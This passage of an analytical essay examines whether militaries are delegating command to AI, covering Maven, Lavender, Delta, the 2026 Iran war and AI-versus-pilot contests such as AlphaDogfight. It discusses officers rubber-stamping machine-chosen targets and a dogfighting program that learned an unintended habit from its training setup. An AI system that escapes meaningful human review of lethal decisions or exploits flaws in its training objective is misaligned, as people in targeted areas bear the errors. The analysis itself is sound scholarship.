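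Suppose a machine that decides alone makes enough serious mistakes, such as attacking an ally, that delegating against a slower rival is worth only 2.5. Holding back is then the best reply to a rival that also holds back. With these numbers, though, Blue should hold back only if it thinks Red is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If both sides fear that two automated forces would start a war neither wants, mutual delegation might be worth 0. Each side would then do better to hold back even if it expected the other to delegate.

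Detection matters because governments can respond to what they discover. Suppose both sides hold back until one catches the other delegating, after which both delegate for good. In the original game, a side that cheats gains one point a year until it is caught and loses one point a year afterwards. If a government values each year at 90 per cent of the year before, cheating leaves it worse off overall as long as its rival catches it within six years. If it expects war soon and values each year at only 70 per cent of the year before, the rival has to catch it within one year for the same result.

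Enforcing limits on machine decisions may be difficult. A drone that waits for approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the approval step overnight. Satellite images can be used to count missile silos, but they don't show what code a drone is running. The strategist Kenneth Payne, in *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command*, doubts that rivals would cooperate on limits, and thinks enforceable definitions would be very hard to agree on while the technology is changing so fast.

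Hill and Gerras give other reasons why Russia and China might go further than the United States. Both have shrinking working-age populations, and their rulers may prefer machines to soldiers who could turn against them. Neither reason has much to do with the speed of combat. The fear of a coup could also discourage automation, since a ruler who distrusts generals may be just as unwilling to trust whoever controls the software.

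The belief that speed gives an advantage can drive the competition even if it is wrong. Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* argues that greater automation is a choice and not inevitable. Its author attended four war games about future forces and complains that the value of digital speed was assumed when it should have been tested. If both governments count the payoff from speed as 4 when it should be 2.5, they will delegate decisions to machines for an advantage that doesn't exist.

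The game also has to be worked through separately for each level of command. Delegation could be worth a 4 in missile defence, where seconds decide the result, and much less in a campaign, where it removes only a small part of the delay. The preface to a NATO Defense College study calls for AI to "out-pace our potential adversaries" and to improve decisions "at every NATO echelon". That is evidence of competitive pressure at all levels, but not of delegation, because a general can get better advice from AI and still make the decision.

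### Other ways to run a faster battle

Commanders can set limits in advance and let machines act within them. According to CEPA, the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that attacks radars, can circle for up to nine hours and choose its own targets, but only within an area and radio frequency band that an operator has selected. The operator makes this decision once for the whole flight.

Setting limits in advance can resemble the bundling that Hill and Gerras warn about, but it gives an officer time to consider what could go wrong. An officer who approves ten requests in two minutes has barely looked at any of them. An officer who spends an hour before the battle deciding which vehicles, roads and times are acceptable may cover 240 later requests. That is only 15 seconds per request, but the officer has spent the whole hour on the general rule. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, calls such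 instructions "advance control directives" and suggests changing the tempo of simulations beforehand so that people stay alert and understand the system.

Payne objects that people often discover what they want only as events unfold. A commander may permit attacks before dawn on all trucks on a road, then learn at 2 a.m. that the enemy has offered to surrender the town. Rules can cover some surprises, such as a loss of communications or the appearance of a bus, but nobody can list every possible surprise.

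Junior officers could also gain authority, as mission command intends. If ten captains share the 60 hourly requests, each has six to answer, which takes 12 minutes an hour. Simonetti and Tripodi's *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* describes a useful precedent from between the world wars, when the German army gave junior leaders more freedom, partly to cope with faster movement over larger areas.

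Captains see less of the wider battle than a general does, and several acting at once may use up the same scarce ammunition. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* also warns that spreading authority across networked units can blur responsibility, in its discussion of the Svod command system. Payne expects the local decision-maker will often be a machine, because a machine can act before senior officers have time to interfere.

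Simonetti and Tripodi expect command to become more centralised, the opposite of mission command. Sensors and networks let a distant leader follow a small unit in real time, and software can prepare the options. A president or theatre commander may then decide directly, bypassing the headquarters in between. The leader may also treat the software as an "oracle" and stop listening to experienced staff. They think centralisation may look especially attractive in a flash war, when there is little time to consult anyone.

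The German 7th Panzer Division had wide freedom to make its own decisions in France in 1940, whereas the entire chain of command watched from afar as the US 1st Marine Division drove into Iraq in 2003. In Afghanistan, the theatre commander often had to approve targets for operations by squads and platoons. These examples show that modern communications can move decisions up the chain of command, but senior leaders may have wanted control for political reasons, such as avoiding civilian deaths, rather than because the fighting was fast.

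Payne doubts that senior commanders have enough attention to micromanage much, and suspects that subordinates often restrain themselves because they think someone is watching. The queue supports his doubt about attention, because a general who takes on 60 requests an hour falls behind as quickly as any other officer. Leaders can therefore keep only a few important decisions for themselves, and someone or something has to choose which ones to send up. If software makes that choice, senior leaders could feel more in control while machines handle most of what used to be staff work.

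### What evidence would tell these apart?

The explanations predict different changes in who approves attacks, how long they take and how large the staffs are.

| Explanation | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Slow approvals | Commanders delegate first where targets leave quickly and approval takes most of the time |
| Overload | Officers spend less time on each request and reject fewer as the backlog grows, while the written rules stay the same |
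| Coordination | Intermediate staffs shrink, even in slow operations |
| Rivalry | Governments loosen rules after learning of a rival's weapons, even where approvals cause little delay |
| Limits set in advance | Commanders give longer instructions before a battle and fewer approvals during it |
| Mission command | Junior officers approve more attacks, with the software's authority unchanged |
| Centralisation | Generals and political leaders make more decisions about small units |

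Overload is the easiest explanation to test. An exercise could mix known false targets into the requests and raise the rate from 20 an hour to 60. If officers catch eight in ten false targets at the lower rate and two in ten at the higher one, Hill and Gerras are right about overload. If officers still catch eight in ten but leave a long queue of requests, they have kept control but slowed the decisions. The exercise should also allow some officers to let requests lapse, since that may be enough to prevent the shortcuts.

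Rivalry is harder to separate from slow approvals as an explanation, because an official who wants to match a rival also has reason to complain about delays. The order of events would help to tell them apart. Slow approvals are the better explanation if an army measured its approval times and found that targets were escaping before it delegated decisions to machines. If it delegated first and looked for delays afterwards, it was probably reacting to its rival.

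## How far up the chain of command has automation already gone?

Several armed forces now use software in combat to find targets and prepare attacks, though officially a person still approves each strike. Higher up, where commanders plan how battles fit into a campaign, the public record as of late 2026 consists mostly of exercises, proposals and budget requests. Most of the published figures come from officials, contractors and unnamed officers, and outsiders have been able to check few of them.

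### Maven in exercises and in Ukraine

The US military started Project Maven in 2017 because it was collecting more drone video than its analysts could watch. The project's best-known product is the Maven Smart System, a software platform built mainly by the data company Palantir. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

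In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, image-recognition models put a yellow box around a possible target in live video. A user selects the target, and the software compares available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel needed. The user picks one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result. Large language models now let users question the software in ordinary language and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

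This is decision support. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a version that also sends each strike request through the chain of command for approval.

The comparison between a targeting cell of 20 people and the 2,000 who did the same work in 2003 also comes from Probasco's study, which is based on interviews with the people who built and used the system. The smaller cell belonged to the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which tested it in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that begin with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. The 2003 cell worked in a real war, so the comparison is better evidence of how much labour the software saves than of how 20 people would cope with an enemy who hides and shoots back.

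Army leaders want firing units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to attack and which to dismiss. If 20 people shared these equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. A single commander approving them all would have 3.6 seconds for each. C4ISRNET reported that soldiers in the exercises could take one target through the process in under a minute, so the goal may be realistic for a 20-person cell but not for one commander. Neither C4ISRNET nor Probasco reports that any unit has reached the goal.

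The US military fielded Maven before it worked well. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book about the project, reports that special operations troops in Somalia found the early software useless and disconnected it. The breakthrough came in 2022, when the 18th Airborne Corps began using Maven to pass the locations of possible Russian targets to Ukraine. The corps passed along 70 locations on some days and 267 on the busiest. The Ukrainians did the firing, so they made the final decision.

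One officer described to Manson how they agreed with the software's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The officer was in the loop but may have been adding very little. It is unclear from the remark how many of the conclusions were wrong, or whether the officer could have checked them. General Chris Donahue, who expanded the corps's early support for Ukraine, expects that "all this stuff will become automated", but the corps's workflow still required approval.

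### Maven in the 2026 war with Iran

The largest test so far began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. He also said people would always make the final decision on what to shoot, as DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) reported.

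Cooper did not name the tools. The command's published fact sheets leave out Maven but mention "special capabilities we can't list here", according to Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. The evidence that US forces used Maven and Anthropic's AI language model, Claude, comes largely from unnamed people familiar with the operations, whom Manson (2026) interviewed for Bloomberg's *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*. A Central Command spokesman told her that AI first screened incoming data so that analysts could concentrate on verifying it. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

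It is hard to tell how much the software contributed. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Cooper compared the attack with the opening assault on Iraq in 2003 and called it nearly "double the scale". The two comparisons may count different things, but if US forces could manage half as much in 2003 without Maven, the tenfold figure needs more explanation than CSIS gives. More aircraft or better missiles would also raise the total. Planners can choose the targets for an opening attack long before a war, so the first day's total is a poor measure of how fast anyone decided.

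The later weeks are a better guide. After three weeks, US forces were striking 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures cited by Newsmax. Manson says Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards (GZERO Media, 2026). If these figures are right, the software could handle at least ten times as many targets as US forces were striking, so something else was limiting the campaign. One limit may have been the supply of targets. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

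None of these accounts gives a figure for the time officers spent reviewing each target, but Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that it was "exceedingly small". The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says that officers "supposedly" review every target before a strike.

The pace of strikes alone does not seem to have forced officers to hurry. At 500 targets a day, one reviewer working around the clock would have just under three minutes per target, and ten reviewers on duty at all times would have almost half an hour. If officers had to look at everything the software could produce, which is 5,000 targets a day, the same ten reviewers would have less than three minutes per target.

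One of the most specific time savings reported from the war came from delivering intelligence rather than choosing targets. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads US Air Force special operations, said that AI had cut the time needed to get intelligence about threats to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. AI sped up the step before the decision, which left the crew more time to respond.

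On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, while GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* (2026) puts it at 168 or more. Media reports have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. But the Pentagon has not released its findings, and GZERO Media cautions that people blame AI for errors even without evidence that anyone used it. Until the findings are public, it is unclear whether officers deferred to the software.

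Cooper also credited "AI war planning" when explaining how US forces had found and attacked targets so quickly, in remarks quoted in GovCIO Media's *Iran Strikes Showcase American AI, Drone and Cyber Advances*. This doesn't show that software planned the campaign, because deciding whether hitting those targets would bring Iran to terms is a different task. Cooper said the United States achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days, yet in late November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and some of the tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Feldstein thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of the strikes with victory, which would be a human mistake at the strategic level.

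### Lavender and the 20-second review

Israel's use of a system called Lavender in Gaza is more disputed. In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the system had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. +972 Magazine attributes the account to six Israeli intelligence officers. UPI (2024) puts the number of alleged targets at 37,000.

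According to the passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without thoroughly checking why the machine had chosen those targets or what intelligence it had used. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. The same source said people often served only as a "rubber stamp". Fortune (2024) notes that the army had previously allowed assassinations only after it had thoroughly assessed the target and found a senior Hamas operative.

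According to Ynet, the officers also said that the army approved extensive use of Lavender after an intelligence unit checked a random sample and judged the system 90 per cent accurate. If that rate held for all 37,000 people, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 of them. Checking only whether a person was male would have caught very few of these errors.

The Israeli army (IDF) rejects this account. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) quotes its reply that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. The Washington Times (2024) quotes the army's denial that it uses AI to identify terrorists and reports that army analysts have orders to examine targets independently. The army also says it strikes only military targets.

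Both accounts could be partly true. An army's rules can require independent examinations while busy officers do little more than glance at the targets. The Conversation compares the reply with an earlier report in which an Israeli intelligence source said that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". But the 20-second figure is one person's description of their own practice, not a measured average, and Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin doubt such reports. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the army's systems.

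Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza* describes the program's purpose as removing the "human bottleneck". The bottleneck in Gaza came mainly from the number of targets, which is different from the argument that approvals become the slowest step when weapons get faster. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. Israel could probably have found 50 officers to spend 20 minutes on each name, which would have taken about a month.

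The army also faced no enemy autonomous weapons that forced it to decide within seconds. According to +972 Magazine, it used a second automated system to track the people Lavender had marked so it could attack them at home, where many presumably stayed for hours. One intelligence officer said superiors were "always pressuring us" for more targets. That pressure could lead to very short reviews even if a person still had to approve every strike.

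### Ukraine's Delta

Ukrainian commanders face more time pressure in drone combat than Israeli officers did when reviewing Lavender's lists. According to *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025), Ukraine's main battlefield software, Delta, combines information from drones, satellites and other sensors and recognises some targets automatically. Its developers add features while units are fighting and deliver updates in days instead of months.

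Kreps gives no decision times for Delta and does not describe it ordering attacks. As far as is publicly known, Delta shows commanders the state of the battle, and they make the decisions. This is weak but useful evidence against a rapid rise of machine command, because if fast engagements quickly pushed machines into higher command, Ukraine's drone war should be one of the first places to show it. But wartime secrecy could be hiding such a change, and much of Delta's development may have happened since Kreps wrote.

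### Software for higher headquarters

Faster targeting can create more work for higher headquarters. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) point out that artillery units that attack targets faster will run out of ammunition sooner unless the army speeds up resupply. They propose software to plan the deliveries. If the army adopts it for that reason, faster fighting will have led to more automation at a higher level, much as the argument from speed predicts. But the artillery would still need human approval to fire, so the pressure to automate would not depend on autonomous weapons.

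Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also propose software to shorten the three-day air tasking cycle. Neither tool exists in the form they describe, though parts may be in development. They think the main obstacle is access to data, much of which individual units keep in slide presentations or their own spreadsheets. Faster software will not help an air headquarters much if an officer has to retype a squadron's figures every morning.

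Every US combatant command, the top level of military headquarters for a region or function, had licences for Maven by early 2026, though the licences alone don't show what staff use the software for. In March 2025 the Pentagon also awarded the company Scale AI a contract under a program called Thunderforge to develop language-model tools for theatre-level planning and decisions, according to IDSA's *Generative AI and Military Applications*.

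### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

In January 2026, US defense secretary Pete Hegseth issued an "AI-first" strategy for the armed forces. Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* reports that a few days later he praised Elon Musk's advice to "accelerate like hell". Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January, cited by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, gives the Pentagon's AI office authority to make data available across the department. That would remove one obstacle to automating staff work, but it doesn't give any software authority to command.

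In March, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget. According to CSIS, he called in his memo for "AI-enabled decisionmaking" to become the cornerstone of a planned network linking US forces and their allies. The Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in its 2027 budget. But in April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, had found that the Pentagon still lacked a framework to guide work on the network.

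Some analysts think the strategy already changes who holds power. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, argue that software affects a commander's judgement by filtering information and shaping the options. They want military doctrine to state where AI may inform or accelerate a decision. Their concern is reasonable, but a human chief of staff also decides which options reach a general, without becoming the commander. The general can reject the options and ask for others if there is time.

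CSIS reports that the Pentagon demanded a contract allowing "any lawful use" of Anthropic's model Claude, while Anthropic insisted on keeping restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. The demand shows that officials did not want a supplier to rule out fully autonomous lethal weapons in advance, but it is not evidence that they had put Claude in control of any.

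### China's virtual commander

Only one of these systems reportedly replaces the commander above the level of individual attacks. The Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University has created a "virtual AI commander" for simulated exercises. According to IDSA, officers playing tactical commanders submit their plans and options, and the program makes a decision or validates theirs. IDSA's account relies on an article by another Indian think tank and gives no decision times.

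The virtual commander has authority only within the exercise, so no real troops move when it decides and nobody dies if it chooses badly. A military college may want such a program for reasons unrelated to combat speed. For example, senior commanders have little time to take part in repeated exercises, and a program can run the same scenario a hundred times. The virtual commander shows that Chinese military academics are willing to try putting a machine in command, but it would count as delegated command only if it directed forces outside the simulation.

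### Has any state delegated command?

Most of these systems grew out of a need to process more data, use fewer people or produce more targets. Under the argument from speed, fast weapons would come first and machine decisions would then spread upward. The Pentagon began Maven because video was going unwatched, and satellite images pose the same problem. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from its satellites. The 18th Airborne Corps showed that it could do its targeting with far fewer people. In Gaza, officers described pressure to produce more targets. Armies with these problems would want the same software even if autonomous weapons did not exist.

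Speed and rivalry still play a part. Cooper praised AI for helping leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". Donahue told Manson that adversaries would force the choice on the United States. That argument seems to reflect fear of a faster rival more than any measured delay in approvals.

The tools have also spread down the chain of command. An Army official told DefenseScoop that some systems were now in wide use, in some cases down to platoons, though two years earlier only corps and higher headquarters may have used them. This could give junior officers more information and more freedom to act, which is the aim of mission command, but it could also let generals watch them more closely.

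Delegated command would mean software committing a headquarters' forces in a real operation without a person's approval. For instance, a program might send a brigade's reserve drones to another sector, and the staff would learn of it afterwards. Ranking targets or drafting a plan would not count. A ship's automatic missile defence would not count either, because it controls only the firing, while the captain still decides where the ship goes and whom it fights.

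A force could also delegate command in practice while keeping a formal approval step, if officers approved whatever the software recommended. No armed force has published the records needed to check this for Maven or Lavender, such as how many recommendations officers rejected and how many errors they caught.

There is no public evidence that any state had delegated command of a battle or campaign to software by late 2026. States delegated decisions about single weapons to software decades ago with automatic missile defences, and Russia has probably done the same with the V2U attack drone. Above the level of single weapons, Lavender is the closest case to delegated command. If the six officers are right, the army had largely handed the choice of whom to kill to software, but people still approved the lists for wide use and decided how many civilian deaths to accept.

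Secrecy makes this conclusion less certain. Maven's budget is classified, and Kraus notes that the project has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. The limits could also change quickly. Task & Purpose calls the extent of AI's future role in the kill chain "fluid", though US military leaders promise that people will make the final decision.

The table sets out the record by command level.

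| Level | Function automated | Formal authority | Status in late 2026 | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single weapon | Detecting and firing at incoming missiles | Captain or crew switches on the automatic mode | In service for decades | Strong on how it works, with few uses in combat |
| Tactical: Maven | Finding targets and ranking weapons | Officers in the chain of command | Used in combat | Good on functions, weak on review times and effect |
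| Tactical: Lavender | Marking people as suspected militants | Intelligence officers | Reportedly used in combat | Six unnamed officers, disputed by the IDF |
| Tactical and above: Delta | Combining sensor data and recognising targets | Ukrainian commanders | Used in combat | Thin, with no decision times |
| Operational: resupply and air tasking | Drafting delivery plans and aircraft schedules | Staff officers and commanders | Proposed | Good on the proposal, by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco |
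| Operational: Thunderforge | Helping staffs plan for a whole theatre | Commanders | Contract awarded in 2025 | Reported contract, with no evidence of combat use |
| Operational: Chinese virtual commander | Deciding on plans from subordinates | The program, within the exercise only | Simulation | Second-hand, from IDSA |
| Strategic | No decision known to be automated | Heads of government | Policy supports wider use of AI | Public statements only, with little known about secret systems |

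## Can machines beat human judgement in tactical fights?

Software can beat a person in a fight by reacting sooner, controlling a weapon more precisely, or making a better choice. Suppose a person and a program each steer a drone at a truck that suddenly turns off the road. The program might start its turn a fifth of a second earlier, fly the turn without overshooting, or work out that the side road ends at a river and wait for the truck there. Only the last of these is better judgement, and most of the contests that machines have won measured it poorly or not at all.

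### A 5–0 win over a fighter pilot

The best-known contest was the final of the AlphaDogfight trials in August 2020, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Eight teams had spent less than a year training programs to fly simulated F-16 fighters in one-on-one dogfights. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, report that Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed Martin by 16 fights to 4 in the deciding match. Heron's program then won all five fights against "Banger", the call sign of an F-16 pilot and graduate of the US Air Force's weapons instructor course. In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, a US Navy squadron commander counted 15 valid gun shots by the program and none by Banger.

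Lockheed's program also beat a graduate of the course 5–0, so the result did not depend on one company's software. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), by the team that built Lockheed's program, reports that the simulation gave the programs the exact position, speed and orientation of both aircraft, with no sensor error, and accepted new commands 50 times a second. The organisers designed the display in Banger's virtual-reality headset to supply the same information, but Banger had to read it while flying.

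An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and within one degree of the line of its nose:

damage per second = (3,000 − distance in feet) ÷ 2,500

Keeping the gun on target for one second at 1,000 feet did as much damage as two seconds at 2,000 feet. The programs did not have to pull a trigger, so Heron did not have to train its program to decide when to fire, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*. The contest tested how well a program could get its gun on target, but not the decision to shoot.

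Faster reactions explain only part of the margin. The Navy commander estimates that when two fighters fly at each other head-on, a gun shot is possible for about three seconds. A pilot who responds a quarter of a second late loses about a twelfth of that time. Heron's program also beat its rivals while updating its commands only about 10 times a second, though many of them apparently used 50. Its developers credited smooth control, which kept the nose on the target while the opponent's aim drifted on and off. Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) reported that a DARPA commentator called this "superhuman aiming ability". But reaction and control are hard to separate completely, because a person who notices each error late also has to correct it more cautiously.

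Heron's program also attacked head-on at close range, a tactic that pilots rarely practise. To avoid collisions, Navy training prohibits head-on gun shots and Air Force training keeps aircraft at least 500 feet apart. Banger thought the program had exploited habits formed under these rules. The tactic suited a contest that rewarded damage and did not penalise near-collisions. It might be reckless with a pilot aboard, but a commander could reasonably accept the risk for an uncrewed aircraft.

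Lockheed's program made a worse choice in the match against Heron. It took 7 per cent more shots, but from farther away, and it tended to break off inside 800 feet when it could have finished its opponent. Pope and colleagues suspect their training method caused this. They had given the simulated aircraft ten times the normal health to give the program more practice at shooting, and it apparently learned to prepare for the next pass instead of winning the current one.

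They also found that running the same program on a different type of graphics chip could turn a win into a loss. The chips' outputs differed by only about a millionth, probably because of rounding, but the differences built up over thousands of commands. Cutting off the extra decimal places solved the problem. Real sensors make much larger errors, so the programs' success with perfect information was weak evidence about how they would fight in a real aircraft.

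Some of the conditions favoured the human. Banger was spared the physical strain of turns at nine times the force of gravity, and could learn from one fight to the next while the program stayed fixed. Banger had also watched the earlier fights, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. In the fifth fight, Banger dived towards the minimum altitude, which Heron's earlier programs had flown below in almost half of their defensive fights. Heron had fixed this weakness, and Banger lasted longer but still lost. The five fights took about ten minutes, too little time to show what a group of pilots might discover in a month. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the agency's program manager claimed a consistent win only "in this limited environment".

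### From the simulator to real aircraft

DARPA and the Air Force next put such programs into the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that carries two safety pilots. It made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, some of them dogfights against crewed F-16s, and the safety pilots never had to take over, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). Edwards Air Force Base reported that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles (1,900 km) per hour in the head-on engagements. These flights showed that a learned program could fly a real fighter aggressively without breaking safety limits. DARPA's program manager played down the question of who had won, telling Breaking Defense that it did not capture the nuance of the tests.

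The closest thing to a public score is an account from Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary who had warned that a force with a human in the loop would lose. In May 2024 he flew in the X-62A against an F-16 flown by a pilot with 2,000 to 3,000 hours of experience. The test covered three versions of the software in about 10 to 12 situations. "It was roughly an even fight," Kendall said, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. His account is one passenger's impression rather than a careful measurement, but it describes a much closer contest than the 5–0 result.

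Even these flights left out much of what makes air combat difficult. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A had not yet used real-world sensors or faced uncooperative adversaries, jamming or other contested conditions. Tests in April 2026 filled part of the sensor gap. An AI agent used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the X-62A towards a T-38 jet, and Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. The announcement does not compare the agent with a human pilot, and moving into position to attack a jet is easier than beating one that fights back. The next upgrade will add a radar, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

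In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was also flying a converted F-16 from the regular fleet, with a human on the loop. The program behind these flights plans to study fights between several aircraft with partial and uncertain information, which would test choices much better than a duel with perfect information.

Chinese military researchers have reported that an AI pilot beat a human in a real dogfight between two small drones, according to Flying's *AI-Powered Pilot Dominates Human Rival in Aerial Dogfight*. The human flew from the ground, probably with a narrower view and a slower response than a pilot in a cockpit, so the loss may be due as much to remote control as to piloting skill.

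### Drone racing and StarCraft

Drone racing tests reaction and control without the perfect information a simulator provides. In 2023, researchers at the University of Zurich reported in *Nature* that their program, Swift, had raced three champion pilots around a course of seven gates, using only the camera, motion sensors and computer on the drone. The pilots had a week to practise on the course. Swift won 15 of the 25 races, and its best time was about half a second faster than the best human time.

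Swift took about 40 milliseconds to respond to its sensors, while the pilots took about 220 on average. It left the start about 120 milliseconds before the pilots, which would account for only a quarter of its half-second lead. Most of the rest came from tighter and steadier flying. Swift crashed in eight of the ten races it lost. The researchers had not trained it to recover from a collision, which human pilots can often do.

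In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human pilots, including former league champions, at a competition in Abu Dhabi. This test was harder in one respect, because the organisers designed the course rather than the drone's makers doing so. But in both cases the gates largely fixed the route, and nobody tried to mislead the drone.

Choice matters much more in StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight while seeing only part of the map. AlphaStar, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat two professionals 5–0 each in matches released in January 2019. However, it could view every visible part of the map at once, and it sometimes controlled its units in bursts faster and more precise than a person could.

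DeepMind then gave AlphaStar a camera view like a human player's and limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute, which is within the range of strong players. Under these limits it ranked above 99.8 per cent of the game's ranked players. This is the best evidence from these contests that a program can choose well, though AlphaStar still benefited from never misplacing a click. DeMay and colleagues cite the result as a case of software outperforming human experts, which slightly overstates it because some players still ranked higher.

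Before DeepMind set the limit on actions, one of the two professionals had won a live rematch against a version of AlphaStar that already used a camera view. He won by repeatedly flying a few units to the edge of its base and pulling them out again. AlphaStar's reactions and control were excellent throughout, but it kept bringing its whole army back to deal with these units, which gave him time to build a stronger force. A good human player would probably have noticed the pattern and left a small guard behind.

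### Interceptor drones in war

Drone interception is the nearest wartime equivalent to these contests. The Lowy Institute reports that both sides in Ukraine are rapidly deploying interceptors that use AI, but a count of successful interceptions would not show which advantage mattered.

Suppose an attack drone swerves just before an interceptor reaches it, accelerating sideways at 10 metres per second squared. If the pilot and the video link together need 0.35 seconds to respond, the target moves about 0.6 metres sideways in that time (½ × 10 × 0.35²). A typical long-range attack drone is about 2.5 metres across, so the delay alone may not cause a miss, but clumsy steering or a video link that fails in the last few seconds easily could.

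An interceptor that steers itself does not need a link to a pilot, which is a real advantage but not a sign of better judgement. The higher hit rates reported for small attack drones that navigate autonomously are also poor evidence of better judgement, because jamming probably caused many of the misses by piloted drones, however well their pilots flew. A fair comparison would test piloted and automated interceptors against the same kind of target in the same weather, with separate results for flights with and without jamming.

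### What the contests leave out

The Royal Aeronautical Society's *Artificial Intelligence and air combat* notes that AlphaDogfight had no missiles, radar or wingmen. Engineers can add these to later trials. Testing whether a machine can decide who is a legitimate target is harder, because every opponent in these contests was one. Heron's program never had to distinguish an enemy aircraft from an airliner, and AlphaStar never had to distinguish soldiers from civilians living among them.

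Surrender can be especially hard to recognise. The laws of war forbid attacks on a person who clearly shows an intention to surrender. A soldier may show this by raising both hands, dropping a rifle or waving a shirt, but a badly wounded one may be unable to do any of these. In May 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut signalled to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to surrender. Its operators dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone, and he did. Software could probably learn to recognise raised hands, but it would also have to deal with a soldier who raises them only until the drone leaves.

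Deception was almost impossible in AlphaDogfight because the simulation gave each program its opponent's exact location. A real opponent can use decoys, hide among civilians or copy the behaviour of friendly troops. These tricks fool people too, but soldiers differ from one another and may not all make the same mistake. A trick that fools one copy of a program may work against every copy until engineers fix the software.

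The contests also give no credit for holding fire. A pilot who breaks off an attack because something looks odd scores nothing in a dogfight simulation, but in war that decision might save an airliner. Training a program only to win such contests would not reward this kind of restraint.

### A mistaken engagement in Afghanistan

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues that people should keep control of lethal decisions, starting from a mistake of his own. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to shoot, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by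 a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

Ramos had three reports that agreed, but they may not have been independent. Suppose there was an even chance that the enemy was at that location, and each report was four times as likely if the enemy was there than if it was not. Three independent reports would then raise the probability to more than 98 per cent. But if the snipers and machine-gunners saw an enemy partly because the radio messages had led them to expect one, the three reports might be worth little more than one, and the probability would be nearer 80 per cent. The Patriot crews of 2003 became overconfident in a similar way when one unit's error seemed to confirm another's.

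Software that simply added up the reports would have made the same mistake. Ramos accepts that a system might have changed the outcome if it had combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions, for example by comparing the suspected enemy position with the Rangers' own locations. But he wants such a system only to inform human decisions.

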